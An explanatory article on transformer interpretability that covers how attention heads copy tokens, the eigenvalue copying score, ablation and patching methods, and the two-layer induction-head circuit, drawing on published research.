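# Copying Heads and Induction Heads: What Attention Computes in Large Language Models

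## What an attention head does, and the claim that heads mostly copy

Large language models are programs that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most are transformers, which stack many similar layers. Attention is the part of each layer that carries information from one position in the text to another, and it is made up of separate units called attention heads that run in parallel. Since 2021, researchers have found that many heads raise the probability of a word that already appears earlier in the text. Some of these, called induction heads, continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that such heads account for most of what a model learns from the text in front of it.

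Much of the detailed work uses small models with public weights, such as GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. How well researchers can tell whether the findings apply to commercial models depends partly on what companies disclose. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), publications document that GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gemini are transformers, and Anthropic's research papers imply that Claude is too, but OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

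### From text to prediction

A model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. The models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In that vocabulary, "Ralph" is one token when a space comes before it, but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph.

For each token, the model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small and can have tens of thousands in large models. Because layers only add to it, its final value is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers added. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

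After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. The model's loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, one tenth gives 2.30, and 1 gives 0. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

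Each layer pairs its attention heads with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position's vector without access to other positions. The MLP expands the vector, typically to four times its width, passes every entry through a nonlinear function that suppresses low values, and projects the result back into the residual stream. In an example from Beckmann and Queloz, once attention has brought "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", an MLP can combine the two and add an associated fact, such as the bridge's location in San Francisco. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

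### One attention head

At each position $i$, a head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It multiplies the vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ by another matrix, $W_K$, to get keys. The dot product of query and key is the attention score, and a softmax over the scores gives weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1. A third matrix, $W_V$, extracts a value vector from each position. The head averages these values with the weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the average back into the residual stream:

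$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j\right)$$

Elhage and colleagues write the same thing as $h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\cdot x$, where $A$ mixes positions and $W_O W_V$ acts on each position's vector alone. The four matrices enter the formula only as two products. $W_Q^{T} W_K$, which interpretability researchers call the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, determines what the head writes, given where it attends.

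A head at the third position of a text can attend to three positions. If their scores are 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head writes the sum of the three positions' OV outputs, each multiplied by its weight. If the OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token it reads by 6 with an attention weight of 1, this head adds about 4.0 to the logit of the first token, 1.5 to that of the second and 0.5 to that of the third. A head whose OV circuit raises the logit of the token it reads is a copying head.

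A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so it must always attend to something. Elhage and colleagues found that heads without a match often attend to a default position, such as the first token, where the value vector is small. So a large attention weight alone is poor evidence that the head moved much information.

The two circuits can be studied separately because the head's only nonlinear step is the softmax. (Transformers also rescale each vector before a layer reads it, which Elhage and colleagues mostly fold into the weights.) With the attention pattern fixed, the output is a weighted sum of matrix products, so it is linear in the input and each source token contributes independently of the others. Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model twice, first to record all the attention patterns and then to repeat the computation with those patterns frozen. In a model with attention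 layers and no MLP layers, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens. One can therefore calculate how a head affects the prediction when it attends to "Ralph" by multiplying the matrices, without running the model on any text.

This works less well in a full-sized model. The nonlinear function in each MLP layer keeps the same method from working, and in deeper layers the vector $x_j$ already includes the output of earlier heads. Where a head attends can then depend on another head's output, and induction heads rely on this.

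### Removing and swapping parts of a model

When the weights are too complicated to interpret directly, researchers intervene on the running model. The oldest intervention is ablation, in which they remove a component's contribution and see what changes.

Zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero, is easy to do, but zero has no special meaning for later layers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that it can push a model well outside its usual range of activations. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over some set of texts, and resampling ablation substitutes its output on a different text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into a constant average and the variation around it. Zero ablation deletes both, while mean ablation deletes only the variation, so a head that writes the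 same vector on every text could look vital under zero ablation and useless under mean ablation. The study still used zero ablation because its mathematics prompts differed too much in length and content to yield a fair average.

Mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resampling ablation, repeated over many texts, averages the effects of different activations, as McGrath and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*. The two methods can give different results because later layers are nonlinear.

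Olsson and colleagues used two versions of zero ablation. Full ablation lets the change affect everything downstream. Pattern-preserving ablation, which they used for their main results, keeps all attention patterns as they were in a run without ablation. It therefore does not measure a head's effect on where later heads attend, so it misses the contribution of a head whose only use is to determine where an induction head attends.

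Activation patching is more selective than ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so patching a component that tracks only the language or the type of question should have no effect.

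What activation patching tests also depends on the direction of the swap. Putting activations from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting normal activations into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, breaking one changes nothing because the other still works, but restoring either one brings the answer back. If the answer needs both heads, breaking either one destroys it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Researchers can measure the effect by the probability of the correct answer, the gap between its logit and that of a wrong answer, or the KL divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that results are sensitive to such methodological details.

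A third tool, which involves no intervention, relies on the final vector being a sum. A researcher can multiply one head's output by the unembedding matrix to see how much that head adds directly to each logit. This direct effect leaves out whatever later layers do with the output. Olsson and colleagues describe a head that attends to the matching word in another language but does not always raise the logit of the right translation, and they guess that later layers complete the translation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) note in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this measurement degrades the further a component is from the output.

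Ablating heads one at a time can also miss redundant heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, fed GPT-2 Small blocks of random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much lower the loss was on the copy. Freezing the five known induction heads at their average output eliminated 60.8% of that reduction. Freezing 30 heads, including those five, eliminated 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of 30 matched by layer. Most of the other 25 heads have almost no effect when ablated individually, so a search through single heads would have missed them.

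Later components can also compensate for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers and found that later layers made up for part of the lost effect, about 70% according to Heimersheim and Nanda. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this for single heads by comparing each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the actual fall in that logit after resampling ablation. For many heads in later layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, though seldom zero.

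Ahmad and colleagues argue that a model seems to repair itself after a head fails because opposition to the main signal weakens, not because backup parts switch on. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on a true-or-false task, they weakened the main signal by degrees and tracked 81 downstream directions, mostly single neurons. The contributions of 68 directions changed linearly with the signal's strength. Of those, 52 were counterweights, which oppose the signal more as it gets stronger, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. It is not known whether this holds beyond the tasks they tried. Whether backups or counterweights explain the apparent repair, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a head does little, and a large effect under zero ablation may partly reflect disruption from an unnatural input.

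### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning means that a model uses the text in its prompt to predict better, without any change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways, which Olsson and colleagues distinguish.

One measure of in-context learning is few-shot accuracy. Researchers give the model a few worked examples, such as English words with their French translations, and count how often it answers the next item correctly. Brown and colleagues' paper on GPT-3 popularized this sense of the term. The other measure, from Kaplan and colleagues' work on how models improve with size, uses ordinary text. Tokens late in a passage are easier to predict than early ones, and the drop in loss measures how much the earlier text improves the model's predictions. Olsson and colleagues compare the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th. They call this choice somewhat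 arbitrary, but they checked it against others.

The token-loss difference is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, so a larger number means more learning. Olsson and colleagues' formal definition subtracts in the opposite order, which makes the score negative for a model that learns, but they switch to the 50th minus the 500th when they present their first argument. They found a difference of roughly 0.4 nats in every model with more than one layer, which means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (as a geometric average).

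A model can improve on one of these measures without improving on the other. For example, it could lower its loss late in a passage just by predicting repeated names, without getting better at translation. The token-loss difference also doesn't change if a model improves equally at both positions. Few-shot accuracy, in turn, depends on which tasks the experimenter picks.

### Three claims in one

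"Heads mostly copy" runs together three statements that call for different evidence:

- (a) Many heads copy what they attend to.
- (b) Induction heads produce most in-context learning.
- (c) Attention chiefly moves information, while MLP layers transform it.

Claim (a) is about OV circuits and goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who tested the weights of a one-layer model without MLP layers and classed 10 of its 12 heads as copying. They were uneasy about how to define copying. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that pick up a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model predict the right pronoun. Such heads copy these features rather than a particular token, so the number of heads that count as copying depends on how strict the definition is.

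Claim (b) is the boldest, but "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" makes it tentatively, saying that such heads "might constitute the mechanism for the actual majority" of in-context learning in large transformers and calling its evidence "preliminary and indirect". The paper defines induction loosely, to include matching similar tokens as well as identical ones, and measures in-context learning mainly by the token-loss difference. A finding that few-shot accuracy depends on other heads would count against the broad reading of (b), but would not settle the version the paper tested.

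For claim (c), Elhage and colleagues call moving information the fundamental action of attention heads, and the view is still current. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Xu and colleagues for a one-layer transformer, in which attention selects and extracts information and the MLP layer retains knowledge. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which studies how models piece words together from their tokens, provides experimental support. Across 6,254 pairs of words with the same first token, the attention output at the second token was nearly identical within each pair, and patching it closed 1% of the gap between a successful and a failed reconstruction. Patching the MLP output closed 53%. These results fit a division in which attention delivers the first token and the MLP layer combines it with the second, although they concern one early layer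 and one narrow task.

The division is not clean even in theory. Beckmann and Queloz observe that a head changes the information it carries, because $W_V$ and $W_O$ are themselves transformations, and that heads can use these matrices to recall facts. They still treat MLP layers as the main site of transformation and recall because those layers are larger. Claim (c) is thus a matter of degree, which is why it needs the word "chiefly".

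## Copying heads in a one-layer model

Claim (a), that many heads copy what they attend to, is easiest to check in the smallest model with attention. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, then multiplied the weight matrices together to get tables relating tokens to tokens. These tables give the effect of each head when it attends to a given token. For most heads, the main effect is to raise the logit of that same token.

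### From weights to tables

The simplest case is a transformer with no layers. Its logits are $W_U W_E\,t$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $t$ is a vector with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The model can't use earlier tokens, so the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows another. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

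An attention layer adds one term for each head. Because heads only add to the residual stream, the whole model multiplies out into a sum:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij} \left(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\right) t_j$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, and $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight of head $h$. The term before the sum is the bigram term again. The product in brackets is the expanded OV table, which has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For each token the head might attend to, the table gives how much full attention to that token would change the logit of every possible next token.

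The attention scores come from a table of the same size, the expanded QK table $W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E$, which holds a score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. Position also affects the scores, because these models add position information to the queries and keys. A few heads attend mainly by position, including one that attends to the current token or the one before it, almost regardless of which tokens they are.

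Together, the two tables give rules that involve three tokens. At the current token, a head attends to an earlier source token and raises the logit of a particular next token. Elhage and colleagues call such a rule a skip-trigram and write it [source] ... [current][next], since any number of tokens can come between the source and the current one. One of their examples is "Israel" ... "K" then "nes", as in "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

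With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say they understand the model in the way one might understand a giant linear regression. There is no hidden algorithm left to find, but nobody can keep all the numbers in mind. They therefore began by looking at the largest entries.

### What the largest entries show

*Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, a set of notes on the paper, describes one typical row. The source token is "perfect", and the current tokens that attend to it most strongly are "are", "looks", "is" and "provides". Attending to "perfect" mostly raises the probability of "perfect" itself, and to a lesser extent "super", "absolute" and "pure". The OV table raises whatever token the head attends to, along with similar tokens, while the QK table limits attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. If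 "perfect" has already appeared in a text, the model is therefore more likely to predict it again, but mainly after words such as "is" or "looks".

The Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series that published the paper, also released automatic listings of large entries. In the listing for a 32-head model, *Attention heads dump (n_head=32, d_head=128)*, the first head copies punctuation. An exclamation mark raises its own logit by 124.81 and that of a double exclamation mark by 84.81. The tables leave out the rescaling of vectors inside the model, so these figures are better for comparing entries within a head than as exact changes in logits. At " didn", the head attends strongly to an earlier curly apostrophe and raises the curly apostrophe's logit by 65.81. This is useful because straight and curly apostrophes are different tokens, and most texts stick to one kind. A dash with a space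 before it raises its own logit by 96.19, but it also raises those of " colour" by 19.12 and " favour" by 17.14, presumably because that dash is more common in British texts.

In Transformer Circuits Thread's *Attention heads dump (n_head=12, d_head=64 (a))*, the first head of a 12-head model mostly links words that occur in pairs rather than copying. If "eat" appeared earlier and the current token is "and", the head raises "drink" by 2.96. After "back" and then "and", it raises "forth" by 3.81. If "left" appeared earlier and the current token is a backslash, it raises "right" by 2.77, which helps with LaTeX, a typesetting language in which the commands for left and right brackets come in pairs. These associations come from the training data. The head still copies a little, since "left" also raises itself by 1.38.

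The program that made these listings selected large entries, with a slight preference for common tokens, so the listings are good evidence of a head's strongest rules but weaker evidence of how it treats a typical token. Comparing attention scores across current tokens also involves an arbitrary choice, because adding the same constant to all the scores from one current token leaves its attention weights unchanged.

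Elhage and colleagues found heads that partly specialize in copying words that can split into several tokens. The name "Ralph" is one token, " Ralph", when a space precedes it. At the start of a paragraph there is no space, and the name splits into "R" and "alph", so copying " Ralph" would not help. When the current token is "R", these heads attend back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". This resembles what an induction head does, since it continues something that appeared earlier. A single layer can do it because the token " Ralph" identifies both the beginning and the end of the name.

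### Errors and omissions in the rules

A skip-trigram involves three tokens, but neither table relates all three. The QK table relates the source to the current token, and the OV table relates the source to the next token. Elhage and colleagues compare this to writing a function of three variables as a product:

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$$

This factoring forces some errors. Suppose a head helps to predict both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". It attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.5 from "in" and 0.25 from "at", and full attention to "keep" adds 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head then adds 2 to both logits after "in" and 1 to both after "at". This makes "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely, along with the two correct phrases. Elhage and colleagues frequently saw such errors in the tables, though they did not measure how much the errors worsened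 the model's predictions.

Other parts of the model can reduce these errors. The bigram term can favor "bay" over "mind" after "at", and two heads could handle the two phrases separately. But *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a follow-up on this problem, points out that giving each skip-trigram its own head stops working when more skip-trigrams share a source token than there are heads. The model may then spread the skip-trigrams across several heads, so that no single head's table shows any of them clearly. Copying largely avoids the problem because the token whose logit should rise is the attended one, whatever the current token is. This may be part of why one-layer models copy so much.

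The rules also compete for attention. If "keep" has a score of 5 and every other token scores far lower, the head attends almost entirely to "keep". If the text also contains a token with a score of 8, the weight on "keep" falls to about 0.05, and nearly all of its effect on "mind" and "bay" disappears. A head can therefore turn a rule off when some other token is present, which would be impossible if the rules simply added up. So one-layer models can do somewhat more than collections of bigrams and skip-trigrams, even though the table entries are exact.

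Reading tables is even harder in large models. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes "interference weights" as a central obstacle to understanding a model's general behavior from its weights. These connections are side effects of packing many features into too few dimensions. The method still works to some extent. *Attention Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams* replaces tokens with features that another network extracted from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and finds connections between them without running the model. Many of these connections were at least somewhat meaningful, and the OV tables were generally easier to interpret than the QK tables.

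### The eigenvalue test

Reading the largest entries can't settle how many heads copy, so Elhage and colleagues summarized each OV table with a single number based on its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a table is a weighted combination of tokens whose effect on the logits is a multiple of the same combination, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If each row of the table $M$ lists the effects of attending to one token, an eigenvector $v$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies $vM = \lambda v$. A positive eigenvalue means the combination raises its own logits.

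In a hypothetical vocabulary of "he", "him", "she" and "her", attending to "he" or "him" adds 3 to the logits of both and subtracts 3 from the logits of "she" and "her", while attending to "she" or "her" does the reverse. If the masculine words have a weight of 1 and the feminine words a weight of −1, the weighted sum of the four words' effects on the logits is 12 for each masculine word and −12 for each feminine word, which is 12 times the original weights. The matrix of these effects therefore has an eigenvalue of 12, and its other three eigenvalues are 0.

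The copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. A table scores 1 if every token raises only itself, all by the same amount, and −1 if every token only lowers itself. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) used negative scores to show that heads in the second layer of a small transformer subtract the vectors they attend to.

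A table that moves every token on to another one should not count as copying, and it doesn't. Take three tokens A, B and C, where attending to A raises B by 1, attending to B raises C by 1, and attending to C raises A by 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

One eigenvalue is 1, because the three tokens taken together raise themselves. The other two are complex numbers, $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$. All three have an absolute value of 1, but they add up to 0, so the score is 0. We can also find this sum without computing the eigenvalues, because it always equals the table's trace, the sum of the entries on its diagonal. Those entries are the effects of each token on itself, and here they are all 0.

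The real tables are far too big for their eigenvalues to be calculated directly, but each table is a product of matrices that passes through only 64 dimensions, the size of a head in the 12-head model. At most 64 of its roughly 50,000 eigenvalues can therefore be nonzero, and multiplying the same matrices in a different order gives a 64-by-64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues.

This test gave the count of 10 copying heads out of 12, which matched what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the tables by eye. The result is unlikely to be chance, because a random matrix tends to have as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and the OV tables showed a similar balance before training. But the result comes from only 12 heads in one small model, and the test covers only the OV side. It doesn't measure how often a head attends to the tokens it would copy. It also doesn't measure how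 large the head's effect is, because dividing by the absolute values removes the scale.

### Why a high score is not proof

A table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logit of a token it attends to, as a table with two tokens shows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so it gets a perfect score of 1. But attending to the second token raises the first token's logit by 2 and lowers the second token's logit by 1, which is the opposite of copying.

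This happens because the two eigenvectors point in similar directions. They are $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue 3, and $(1,-2)$, with eigenvalue 1. The second token is $(0,1)$, which is the first eigenvector minus the second. The table multiplies $(1,-1)$ by 3 and leaves $(1,-2)$ unchanged, so the second token becomes $(3,-3) - (1,-2) = (2,-1)$. Its own entry is now negative, even though both eigenvalues are positive. This could not happen if the eigenvectors were at right angles. The eigenvectors of a real head's OV table need not be at right angles, so Elhage and colleagues describe a matrix with positive eigenvalues as "copying on average".

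They considered two more direct measures. The first is the diagonal itself, which shows whether each token raises its own logit. In their one-layer models the diagonal entries were mostly positive. In the example above the entries are 5 and −1, so checking each one shows that the second token lowers its own logit, which the positive sum hides. The second measure is rank, or how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. A looser version counts a token if its own logit is among the few it raises most, to allow for tokens that differ only in a capital letter or a space. Rank can also measure the reverse of copying. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found a head in GPT-2 Small for which 84.70% of tokens have their own logit among the ten they lower most.

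Rank is a stricter test than the diagonal of whether a head mainly copies. In the 12-head listing, "good" raises itself by 1.78 but raises "bad" by 2.80 and "evil" by 2.56, so it counts as copying on the diagonal but fails a test that requires the token to rank first. Elhage and colleagues found that all the measures indicated copying in their models, but considered none of them a fully robust definition. They kept the eigenvalue score as a working choice.

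In the example with "he" and "she", the table has a perfect score, but when the head attends to "he", it raises "him" just as much as "he". The head copies gender but not the exact word. Some heads in slightly larger models copy gender, number and tense in the same way. Elhage and colleagues saw none in their one-layer models, but they thought such heads were copying in a meaningful sense. The eigenvalue score alone doesn't distinguish them from heads that repeat the exact word. The rank measure would only partly help, because its looser version also counts near matches.

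### Why one layer can't find what came next last time

Copying in a one-layer model depends on which tokens usually follow which in the training data. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and "Dr Patel", with each surname a single token, and "Ms" later appears again. A head can attend from the second "Ms" to both surnames, since either could plausibly follow. To favour "Okafor", it would need the information that "Okafor" followed "Ms" earlier in this text. But in a one-layer model the key at "Okafor" depends only on that token and its position, so it carries no information about the "Ms" before it. The head could instead attend to the earlier "Ms", but the value there holds only "Ms", so copying it would not help predict "Okafor".

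Attending by position doesn't solve this either. A head can attend one position back, but the distance from the second "Ms" to the name after the first one varies from text to text. Another head could move "Ms" forward to the position of "Okafor", but all the heads in a layer compute their keys from the same input, so no head in that layer could use the moved information.

*Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* gives an example of the mistakes a copying head can make in a one-layer model. A text mentions a panting dog and later reaches "it was a hot", where the right next word is "day". A head that attends to plausible next words attends to "dog" and raises its logit, because "hot dog" is a common phrase. The bigram term and the other heads may prevent the mistake, but this head cannot check whether "dog" followed "hot" earlier in the text.

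A single layer is also badly suited to the task. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) study a model that must output, for each token, whatever followed the most recent earlier occurrence of that token. They prove that one layer can do this for every text of length $n$ only if the product of the number of heads, the vector dimension and the bits of precision grows at least in proportion to $n$.

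The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. They build a sequence by putting one of Bob's markers before each of Alice's bits. The marker is a question mark before the bit Bob wants and a 0 before all the others. The sequence ends with another question mark, so the correct output there is the bit Bob wants.

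In one layer, each head's output is a weighted average of contributions from individual tokens. Alice can therefore compress all her bits into one average vector and one total weight per head, and send these to Bob, who adds the contributions of his own tokens and computes the answer. But a message that lets Bob recover any one of $k$ bits must contain at least $k$ bits. Since the sequence has $2k+1$ tokens, the message and the model must both grow with the length of the text. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and the precision only has to grow with the logarithm of the length.

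This result concerns very long texts and doesn't by itself explain what Elhage and colleagues saw. With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and, say, 16 bits of precision, the product is about 147,000, while their models process at most 2,048 tokens, so the bound doesn't rule out success at that length. However, the proof allows any function for turning the model's final vector into an answer, while a real one-layer model has only a fixed unembedding matrix. Experiments suggest the difficulty is practical too. Sanford and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bietti and colleagues, who found it hard to train one-layer transformers on a version of the task but succeeded with two layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the theory to heads that match several preceding tokens instead of one, and proves that two layers are enough for any number of them.

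Single-layer rules may still be useful while a deeper model is learning. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), heads in the first layer of a two-layer model helped lower the loss early in training, perhaps by using skip-trigrams. By the end of training, induction heads had formed in the second layer. Removing the first layer's direct contribution to the output then reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%.

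## The two-layer circuit that continues repeated text

A second attention layer removes the obstacle that stops a one-layer model, because a head in the first layer can write "Ms" into the vector at "Okafor" before a head in the second layer computes its keys. Elhage and colleagues found such pairs of heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and called the second-layer heads induction heads. Olsson and colleagues explain the name by analogy with inductive reasoning.

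### Three steps from "urs" to "ley"

The first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which Elhage and colleagues used as an example, introduces the Dursley family. Suppose a model reads "Dursley" as three tokens, " D", "urs" and "ley". It has read the name once and has now reached the second "urs". The circuit predicts "ley" in three steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from the first "ley" to the position just before it, and copies "urs" from there into the vector at "ley".
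2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, the second "urs". Its key at "ley" comes from the copy of "urs" written there in step 1, so query and key match and the attention score is high.
3. The induction head attends to "ley", and its OV circuit raises the logit of "ley".

After the first step, the vector at "ley" holds both the token itself and the token before it. The induction head's QK circuit uses the "urs" part to determine whether the head attends to this position, and its OV circuit uses the "ley" part to determine what the head writes. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found the same structure in a replication published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In his models, the previous-token head copies the previous token into a separate set of directions in the residual stream, and the induction head's QK circuit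 maps it back for the comparison.

Unlike a copying head in a one-layer model, an induction head would make "dog" more likely after "hot" only if "dog" had followed "hot" earlier in the text. It can also continue an invented name that never occurred in training. If the current token hasn't appeared earlier in the text, the head attends to the start-of-text token and has little effect on the prediction.

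### How one head feeds another

Elhage and colleagues use the word "composition" for a later head's use of an earlier head's output. In K-composition, which the "Dursley" circuit uses, the earlier output enters the later head's keys through $W_K$. In Q-composition it enters the queries through $W_Q$, and in V-composition it enters the values through $W_V$. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Q- and K-composition affect where the later head attends, while V-composition supplies the content it moves.

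V-composition makes two heads act as one, and Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. For example, if each head attends to the previous token, together they can move information two positions. To test whether virtual heads mattered in their two-layer model, they fixed all the attention patterns and measured how much the loss improved when outputs could pass through two heads in a row. The improvement was small, though they expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

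To see K-composition in the weights, take a current token $t_i$ and an earlier position $j$. If the previous-token head puts all its attention one position back, the induction head's score for position $j$ includes the term

$$t_i^{T}\, W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

The product, read from right to left, embeds the token at $j-1$, passes it through the previous-token head's OV circuit, and compares the result with the current token in the induction head's QK circuit. $W$ is another table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Large positive entries on its diagonal mean that the head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token.

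Elhage and colleagues write this term as $\text{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W$. The identity matrix, $\text{Id}$, keeps the information in the query at its own position. $A^{\text{prev}}$ is the previous-token head's attention pattern, which moves the information in the key forward by one position. $W$ scores how well the query and key information match.

Suppose the entry of $W$ for "urs" with "urs" is 8, and the other 99 positions in the text score 0. The induction head then gives "ley" an attention weight of $e^8/(e^8+99)$, or about 0.97. If the previous-token head puts only 70% of its attention on the previous position, the score falls to 5.6 and the weight to about 0.73. The induction head therefore depends on an accurate previous-token head, even though that head may contribute little to the prediction directly.

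The eigenvalue test for copying also works for matching, because a table that matches each token to itself has the same form as one in which each token raises its own logit. Elhage and colleagues scored every head on both, using $W$ for matching and the OV table for copying. All the induction heads had strongly positive scores on both. The researchers had first noticed these heads for their unusually strong K-composition, so they considered whether the result was circular. Strong K-composition doesn't guarantee either score, though, because it could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues in $W$, and it doesn't constrain the OV table.

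### A correction to the composition diagram

Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly two heads compose by multiplying their matrices and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the factors:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\rVert_F}$$

This is the version for K-composition, where $W_{QK}$ is short for $W_Q^{T}W_K$ and $W_{OV}$ for $W_O W_V$. The Frobenius norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ratio is high if the later head reads from the directions that the earlier head writes to. They subtracted the ratio expected for random matrices of the same shape. The only significant connection in the diagram they published in 2021 was K-composition between a single first-layer head and the induction heads.

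They later found a bug in the code behind this diagram. To save time, the code reordered the matrices before taking the norm. Moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, but it can change the Frobenius norm. With

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

the product $AB$ is all zeros and has norm 0, while $BA$ equals $A$ and has norm 1. Both products have only zero eigenvalues.

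The code had accidentally measured how far the induction head's query uses the same directions that the previous-token head writes to, which is close to the induction mechanism itself. This highlighted the induction circuit and hid other connections. In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. So even in this small model, some induction heads use more than the two-head circuit.

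### A second route, through positions

GPT-2 seems to have another way to build induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues call pointer arithmetic. Suppose the first "urs" is at position 40 and "ley" is at position 41. At the second "urs", an earlier head attends to the first one and copies its position, 40, instead of the token. The induction head turns 40 into 41 in its query and attends to position 41. This mechanism needs no previous-token head and uses Q-composition, since the earlier head's output enters the induction head's query.

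A single matrix can do the "add one" step for every position if the model represents positions with sine and cosine waves, because moving one position along is then a rotation by fixed angles. But the earlier head can copy a position only if the residual stream contains it. GPT-2 adds position information there at the start, while the models in the two Anthropic papers add it only when they compute queries and keys. *Induction heads—illustrated*, a visual guide to both routes, notes that a model without position information in its residual stream could in theory work it out, but its author knew of no evidence that models do this.

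### The test on random tokens

Ordinary text is a weak test of the mechanism, because a head that copies plausible next words will often choose the same token as an induction head. Elhage and colleagues therefore gave their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which is unlike anything in the training data. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence.

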